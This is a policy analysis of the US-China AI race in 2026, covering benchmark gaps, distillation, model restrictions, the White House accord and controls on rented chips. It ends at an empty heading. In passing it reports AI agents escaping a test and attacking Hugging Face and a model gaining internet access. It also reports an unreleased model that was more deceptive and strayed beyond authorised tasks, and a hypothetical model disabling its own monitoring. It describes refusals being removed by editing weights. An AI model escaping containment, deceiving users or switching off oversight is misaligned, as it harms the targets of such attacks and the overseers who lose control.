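In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) combined the results with a method from school testing that estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. The probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

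p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)),

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's version of this scale, every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. V4's closest match was GPT-5, which was eight months older.

DeepSeek's tests put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI found a larger gap, largely because it used different benchmarks. On one public mathematics exam, V4 scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer can pick benchmarks on which its model does well, and public questions can end up in training data. CAISI committed to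 its benchmarks before it saw the results. It belongs to a department that promotes American AI, but testers without that role found similar gaps.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. It has a similar index for hacking, which Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The GLM models in the table come from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.

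| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese against best American models since 2023, general ability | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight against best closed models since January 2026, general ability | 4 on average |
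| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |

Epoch's two averages differ because they cover different periods and different groups of models. AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed by mid-2026.

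CAISI's trend lines compare publicly released models, so they leave out any that American companies are holding back. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview to its partners, the US lead was longer than a comparison of public models would have shown. Such comparisons could also overstate the lead, because the Chinese government may be able to use a model before its developer publishes the weights.

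### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the "near parity" claims

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had overtaken Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena while costing 40 per cent less. Arena is a site where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 but Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

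A week later, British and American testers reported that K3 was much worse than the best American models at breaking into computers, even though people like its answers. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 took full control of the target in none of 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against step 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

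The smallest figure in circulation for the gap between US and Chinese models is 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Stanford has measured this gap with Arena ratings. If the leading model's rating is about 1,500, a gap of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and the leader would win roughly 56 per cent of head-to-head votes. The percentage means little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Converting the gap into months would require knowing how fast ratings rise.

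Rankings also change quickly. Artificial Analysis, a company that scores models on many benchmarks, ranked K3 third in the world in July, but newer American models had pushed it to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the company's index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Some of that gap exists because Artificial Analysis had recently added benchmarks on which Chinese models do worse.

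GLM-5.3 is the hardest case to judge. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai announced the model on August 14 but withheld the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in the hands of malicious actors. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on the Chrome benchmark, and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could be due to chance.

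Anthropic competes with Z.ai and stands to benefit from alarm about open weights. Irregular, the testing company, also found a reason to distrust the scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had used memorised code in about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Memorisation doesn't explain all the results, since Anthropic's researchers also got the model to find several browser-engine flaws that they believed were unknown and combine them into an attack. A reasonable reading is that GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview on one important skill, but Barry's estimate of six to seven months is a better guide to its overall hacking ability.

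### How much time a restriction buys

Suppose that rivals reach a given ability g months after an American company, and that the company or the government withholds the model for w months. People denied the model get the same ability when the restriction ends or when an equivalent appears, whichever comes first, so the restriction delays their access by at most the smaller of w and g months.

Delay also shortens the time a developer can sell a model as the best available. That period lasts about g months, so a delay of w months uses up as much as w ÷ g of it. The table uses a low estimate of four months for g (Epoch's average for open-weight models in 2026) and a high estimate of eight (CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4).

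| Restriction | Most time gained if g = 4 | Most time gained if g = 8 | Share of the lead used up if g = 4 | Share of the lead used up if g = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days, as with Fable 5 | 18 days | 18 days | 15% | 7% |
| 30 days, as in Trump's June order | 30 days | 30 days | 25% | 12% |
| 90 days, as in the May draft | 90 days | 90 days | 74% | 37% |
| Indefinite | 4 months | 8 months | 100% | 100% |

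A smaller lead doubles the relative cost of a short review without reducing the time gained, and it halves the gain from an indefinite ban. Both columns of costs are upper limits, because a developer can run its own tests during a review, sell its older models and keep working on the next one. The gains are upper limits too, because a closed model with good safeguards gives criminals little even when it is on sale. Attackers also care about price. According to AISI, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 at advertised rates. V4 got much less far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

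Mythos Preview gives a rough check on these numbers. Anthropic announced it on April 7, and GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, so restricting Mythos Preview kept comparable exploit-writing ability from the public for at most about four and a half months. GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable, went on sale in April, but with safeguards. Defenders did not fully use the time, since most of Project Glasswing's findings had not reached a maintainer after about five months. The value of another month of delay therefore depends on how many people are available to check and fix software.

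### What could lengthen or shorten the lead

Chips are probably the main reason for the US lead. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Qian argues that China's supposed advantages in electricity, talent and data don't make up for a shortage of advanced chips and memory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power doesn't add computing without chips to use it. In November, Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

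Tom's Hardware cited an estimate that chip limits and stronger defences against distillation could stretch the US lead to nine months. Under the formula above, an indefinite restriction would then gain up to nine months, while a 30-day review would still gain 30 days. Restricting a model may also lengthen the lead a little, because it keeps Chinese developers from training their own models on its answers.

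China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Customers who switch from American companies to Chinese ones narrow that gap and could help pay for the next Chinese models. Z.ai marketed GLM-5.2 within days of the June cut-off by promising access without borders, as Lawfare noted. But a company that downloads free weights may pay Z.ai nothing. American companies therefore lose more revenue than Chinese ones gain, unless Chinese developers start to charge. Some have begun to, with new licences that require certain large commercial users to negotiate terms.

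### Distillation

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models into smaller ones, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid customers to use their models' answers to build rival models.

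The three American companies began sharing information to detect copying of AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. In April the Trump administration accused Chinese entities of running industrial-scale copying campaigns. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would have the government identify Chinese and Russian offenders and consider sanctioning them or adding them to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.

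The accusations became more specific in July. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said that Moonshot may have operated a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale, and had trained on advanced systems it was not authorised to obtain, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). On September 8 the FBI, the NSA and CISA jointly warned about "malicious" distillation by Chinese developers. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

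The published numbers suggest that distillation explains part of Chinese models' progress. If each exchange Anthropic reported produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 32 billion, or 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. So distillation could not have replaced the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It can help much more with the later stage, in which developers use a smaller number of good examples to teach a model to reason and use tools. Qian cites an estimate that the later stage's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing rose from 5 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent by late 2026.

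Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not comment, and the researchers' suspicion alone can't establish how it trained the model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because American safeguards block many hacking requests, which leaves few good answers to copy. Distillation is a weaker explanation for GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview. Chinese developers could hardly have collected that model's answers, since only selected partners had access. Z.ai might have copied from other strong models, but it must also have done a good deal of the work itself.

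If American companies keep improving their defences against distillation and the US lead grows, that would be better evidence of how much distillation mattered. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and developers increasingly hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers. However, the government tightened access to rented chips at almost the same time, so even a clear change in the lead would be hard to attribute to either cause.

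### American companies that use Chinese models

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on November 20, after a seven-month investigation. Their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because the models cost less, companies can adapt them freely, and they perform close to the frontier.

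The chairs studied three companies. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor, now owned by SpaceX, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Airbnb had said earlier that it did most of its AI work with American models and used Chinese ones only through approved American providers.

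Nobody knows how much American companies use Chinese open-weight models in total. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60 per cent of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure probably overstates their share among large companies, which often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. It also leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

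Uren also cites the chairs' finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The gap depends heavily on which American model a buyer would otherwise choose. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, and found that V4 ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the benchmark. A company that needs a cheap model therefore has American options, but GPT-5.4 mini is closed, so the company cannot download it or run it privately.

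The chairs compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. Their 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. The ban would extend an order made public in October that keeps DeepSeek out of civilian agencies' systems. The chairs also proposed a national programme to build American open-weight models.

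The Huawei comparison only partly fits. A model running on a company's own servers doesn't need to send anything to China, and its developer can't switch it off. But the chairs are right that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. A model might also contain a hidden flaw or bias that ordinary tests miss. DoorDash told the committees that it treats models' outputs as untrusted and checks their files for tampering. Uren called the chairs' treatment of these risks "a bit handwavy", because undetected problems are possible in any AI system. He thought the larger danger was that Chinese models would win the market by being cheap and good enough.

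Bans on use, such as removing DeepSeek from American contractors' offices, also don't stop attackers from using the models. The chairs cited a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Open models help defenders too. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face relied partly on open-weight models to fight off OpenAI's agents after they broke out of a test and attacked the company. Some safety research requires access to weights, and AISI uses open models for it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argued for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. The chairs acknowledged much of this in their July letter to DoorDash, recognising that companies choose Chinese models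 partly to avoid depending on a few American suppliers. The House Committee on Homeland Security described the aim as better American alternatives and safeguards suited to sensitive uses.

A general ban could also violate the First Amendment's protection of speech because the weights are freely available online, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. He and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security preferred rules for government purchasing. The chairs' proposals mostly take this approach, which is easier to defend in court and leaves ordinary businesses free to choose their models.

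### After a developer publishes the weights

American export controls don't cover published weights, or a Chinese company's upload of a model from Beijing. The chairs estimate that removing the safeguards from such a model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by editing its weights, and the model kept most of its other abilities.

Limits on chip exports and rentals can still slow the next Chinese release and restrict how widely a hostile government can run the current model. The trade blacklist makes it harder for listed Chinese developers to buy American technology, but it did not stop Z.ai, which was already listed, from releasing GLM-5.3.

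American developers are easier to regulate before they publish a model's weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argued that mandatory safety reviews would be meaningless without a ban on models that fail them. The usual objection is that such a ban binds only American companies, while Chinese weights spread worldwide in minutes. Just Security also expected export controls on open models to leak, and preferred basing each model's release on its risks. The objection holds if a Chinese equivalent is already available, because a ban then achieves almost nothing. If the American model is g months ahead, a ban can delay the spread of its capabilities by up to g months, just as withholding a closed model would.

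Beijing could limit exports of Chinese AI models, which Washington can't do. It was reportedly considering such limits in July, including on open-weight models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Export limits would keep American restrictions working for longer. They would also leave American companies that rely on Chinese models without updates, which strengthens the chairs' warning about dependence.

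The White House and the chairs both want strong American open-weight models so that companies at home and abroad don't build on Chinese ones. There is evidence that companies would use an American alternative. CAISI found in late 2025 that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a month after release, had less than 5 per cent of the downloads that OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, had at the same age. The chairs' programme would give developers public computing power and shared testing. It would also give them "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, which amounts to authorised distillation.

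An American open-weight model that only matches the best Chinese one adds little risk. One that is clearly better at hacking would give every rival that ability on the day of release, ending the US lead in it. To avoid this, someone has to compare each model with the best Chinese one before its weights are published. The government's early-access framework reportedly covers only closed models, so that comparison is left to the developer.

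## September to December 2026: calls to slow down, the company accord and the federal task force

The break-ins by AI agents that summer convinced Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the industry was moving too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, he called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars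 of damage.

He did not want companies to stop training models. By "pacing" he meant that they should take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks.
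2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help, since competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'*, Altman wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI intended to admit evaluators too; Musk wrote "Dario is right".

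Trump rejected the call for a slowdown within two days. He told reporters at his Doonbeg resort that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On September 24, before meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He added that China agreed and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the Justice Department.

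Some critics of the industry distrusted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that applied to everyone would help preserve its position. But the leading company also has the most sales to lose from delay, and Anthropic accepted evaluators before any rival had to. Karpf also asked whether the industry should police itself at all, a question that became more pressing later that month.

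### Would a slowdown work?

Amodei and Trump agree that the United States has to stay ahead in AI. After a White House meeting in late September, Amodei repeated the president's line that whoever wins AI wins. They disagree about whether the country can give up some of its lead for safety.

Most estimates put the US lead over China at four to eight months. If the lead is seven months and American developers work at half speed for a year while Chinese developers don't slow down, the Americans make six months' progress and the Chinese make twelve, so the lead shrinks to one month. Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous. At half speed, gaining one year means slowing down for two, which uses up twelve months of lead, more than the United States probably has. This calculation overstates the loss, because Chinese developers who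 learn from American models would slow down somewhat too. Still, Trump is right that the United States could not slow down that much alone without risking its lead.

Amodei's answer is to widen the US lead while slowing down. He wants tighter limits on sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). But these measures give Beijing less reason to cooperate, since they ask China to slow down and accept a permanent shortage of chips. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a deal that keeps it in second place forever, so Washington would need a credible threat to get such a deal. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and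 preserve American dominance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

Verification is also difficult. Evaluators with employee-like access could tell whether an American company was keeping to a limit, but checking Chinese companies in the same way would require Beijing to let outsiders into its most valuable laboratories. Counting chips in large data centres would be easier, but it would miss progress from better algorithms, as with Anthropic's 2026 models, so a laboratory could break an agreement without building anything visible from outside. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the government speed up work on verification technology so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements later.

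The administration replies that a lead makes the country safer. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that not being first increases the risks, "particularly from our adversaries", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). This is a good argument about foreign hackers but a weaker one about accidents. The United States was ahead throughout the spring and summer, and OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face. A national lead also doesn't give individual companies time to spare, since OpenAI's closest competitor is Anthropic, not a Chinese company.

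Trump's reliance on the Justice Department has a similar gap. Computer-crime laws mostly punish people who intend to break in, so prosecutors have a hard case to make when agents break into a computer by themselves during a test.

Fist and colleagues, from the Institute for Progress, take a position between the two. They are not sure the benefits of slowing down outweigh the downsides, and suggest that the government decide in advance how much automation of AI research would be dangerous. If companies crossed that line, officials would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing tools. They also want a longer lead over China, to gain time and bargaining power. The plan would have little downside if the danger never appeared, but officials would need to know far more than they do now about what happens inside the companies.

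### What Trump and Xi agreed

During the summit, Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" and said competition between the two countries should stay within bounds. Bessent had discussed the subject with his Chinese counterpart that week and said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

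On September 25 the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed the dialogue and the channel in *Urgent* (2026), but still called the technology AI.

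The channel could help in an emergency. If AI agents escaped from a test in Shanghai and attacked an American power company, a quick call from Chinese officials would make Washington less likely to treat the accident as a deliberate attack. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that the value of such a hotline would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it. The announced terms did not limit what either country could build.

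Trump made clear that he did not want much more. On September 29, he said the United States was leading and asked, "Why would I want to do anything?" On November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, he said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also said AI had "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully, Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported.

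Ten days earlier, on November 9, six governments, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. Google, Meta and China did not sign. Neither did the United States, so the American signatories made promises to foreign governments that their own government had declined to make. With no deadlines and so much left to each company's judgement, the Paris Call commits them to little more than the companies' agreement with Trump does.

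The White House had few allies in this position (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). But Xi's support for human control has not yet required China to give anything up, and Trump may be right that Beijing also wants no limits on its developers.

### What OpenAI did on its own

OpenAI's conduct gives some support to Trump's belief that companies will police themselves. The company says it stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. When it resumed, it kept frontier training off the live internet.

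On September 28, during this pause, OpenAI also said it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not met the company's safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks its users had authorised. Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing sometimes meant "not training a model".

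No official ordered these decisions, which delayed OpenAI and probably reduced its sales. The pause was also broader than the government's June action against Anthropic, which left Anthropic free to train new models. However, OpenAI acted while a House subcommittee was seeking answers about the Hugging Face breach and state attorneys general were investigating, and just after its own chief executive had endorsed slowing down.

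The pause was also short, and OpenAI alone decided when the danger had passed. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so shelving the earlier model delayed its next release by about a month. The episode is good evidence that a company will stop when it finds a serious fault in its own model, but weak evidence that it would pause for a year while a rival kept going.

### The White House accord

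On the morning of September 29, Trump promised he would "never stifle" the growth of AI. That afternoon he announced that the leading companies had signed a voluntary agreement with him. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signers as Trump, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop models, were not among them.

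The signers agreed to four layers of checks in the one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence:

- **Internal controls.** Each company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and make sure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** Its staff will check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
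- **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment of the controls.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

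The first commitment covers companies' own tests, which the government's early-access framework does not cover. It also covers biological and chemical risks and the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes, none of which Trump's June order addressed.

Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his own, but it calls for less. An evaluator with employee-like access can watch the company's work every day, while an auditor may see only what the company shows it during a review. Rugaber and colleagues also noted that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures.

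Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. House Speaker Mike Johnson more accurately described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). The accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). Musk described this as "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than each company grading only its own.

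The four layers closely resemble the way American companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. Trump and the AI companies copied this structure without the laws that back up each layer in finance. Enron had an outside auditor and an audit committee when it collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a body to set auditing standards and inspect auditors, and by threatening executives with prison if they knowingly certified false accounts.

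### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, according to Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task* (2026). They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and how the federal government should respond, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027.

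Clayton has no background in technology. He was a Wall Street lawyer and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows the system of controls and audits that the accord resembles. His appointment gives the spy agencies more influence. In May, Commerce officials had opposed a bigger role for his office, and their department still runs the reviews of new models.

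Trump's advisers remain divided over how much oversight AI needs. Curi (2026) placed Michael with Sacks among those who worry that rules will slow development and weaken competition, in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. Michael is one of the task force's four leaders, so the sceptics have a say in anything it recommends. Kupor told Curi that everyone agreed on the main point, that "we need to win". He also suggested that the task force might divide AI regulation among existing agencies, though he thought it too early to know.

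Kupor's main objection to a law is that AI changes too fast. He argued that rules based on what people know today would soon be obsolete and could have unintended consequences. The fate of the 10^26 threshold supports him, but it is only an argument against writing fixed numbers into law. Congress could instead require an audit and let a regulator update the standards, as it did for financial accounts.

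### The December 3 deadlines

The accord had no dates for two months. On December 3 the task force met with the six companies, and the White House announced the first dates, according to CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for setting up internal controls |
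| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The wording is weakest for the board committee meeting, which the companies only "will aim to" hold on time. The order of the dates is also awkward, because an auditor hired on December 31 may have no agreed standards to check against for another month, and the directors may meet before the auditor has found anything. The task force's report is due a day after the January deadlines, which is too soon to judge whether the arrangement works.

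A company that misses a date faces no fine, and officials get no new power to block its models. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* explained the same about the accord itself. The likely consequences are bad publicity and the president's displeasure. Anthropic's experience in June suggests that his displeasure can harm a company, but that depends on his mood and on whether officials can find another law to use.

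Kupor and other officials believe that outside audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law that can rival traditional oversight. They're partly right. If a company tells investors that an auditor checks its models when none does, it could be sued for misleading them. Directors who ignored an auditor's warning could also have to answer to shareholders. But securities law protects investors mainly by making companies disclose risks, and it rarely makes them reduce those risks. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale warned of possible existential risks to humanity, and a company that gives such a warning can still sell its shares and keep building.

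### A control or a substitute for one?

The administration's case for the accord is that it got all six companies to accept the same checks within weeks, while Congress had passed nothing. It covers dangers that the government's own review leaves out, it can change as the technology does, and it doesn't slow anyone down in the race with China. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord was meant to balance room for innovation with regulation. The December dates make the promises easier to check. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord.

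Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about the risks of AI. That description fits the president's remarks, such as his question about why he would want to do anything, but it is less fair to Bessent, who helped create the review of new models and the channel with China. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that the companies' aims would match the public's interest and warned that the consequences of incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the harm.

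The accord depends heavily on the companies. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's new model sometimes switches off its own monitoring, and tells the board committee, which is supposed to get the problem fixed. If the directors decide that the fix can wait and release the model, nothing in the accord lets the auditor or the government stop them or requires anyone to tell the public.

The accord is therefore a substitute for a control for now. It could become the basis of one if Congress made the audits compulsory, which the signers suggested might make sense. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how far companies could let AI take over its own development. He again rejected a complete pause, saying it was neither possible nor desirable and that authoritarian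 states must not build the most powerful AI first.

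## November 2026: export controls reach rented computing power

The White House let American developers regulate themselves but tightened control of the chips that Chinese developers use. Since 2022, BIS had restricted where American chips could be shipped but had done little to control who could use them remotely. On November 16, 2026, it released a rule on renting computing power abroad. As an interim final rule, it took effect three days later, before the public had a chance to comment.

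### How Chinese companies rented chips they could not buy

BIS could stop Nvidia from shipping its Blackwell chips to Shanghai, but a company there could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its data over the internet and download the finished model. In *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports*, Horsley (2026) compared this to living where gambling is illegal and using a website based where it is legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised cloud companies that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

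*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) described several such rentals, all of which were legal. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, trained AI systems on about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

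Tan argued that renting also weakened the US government's bargaining position on chip sales, because a company that can rent a Blackwell has less reason to buy an H200.

### The rule that Commerce did not write

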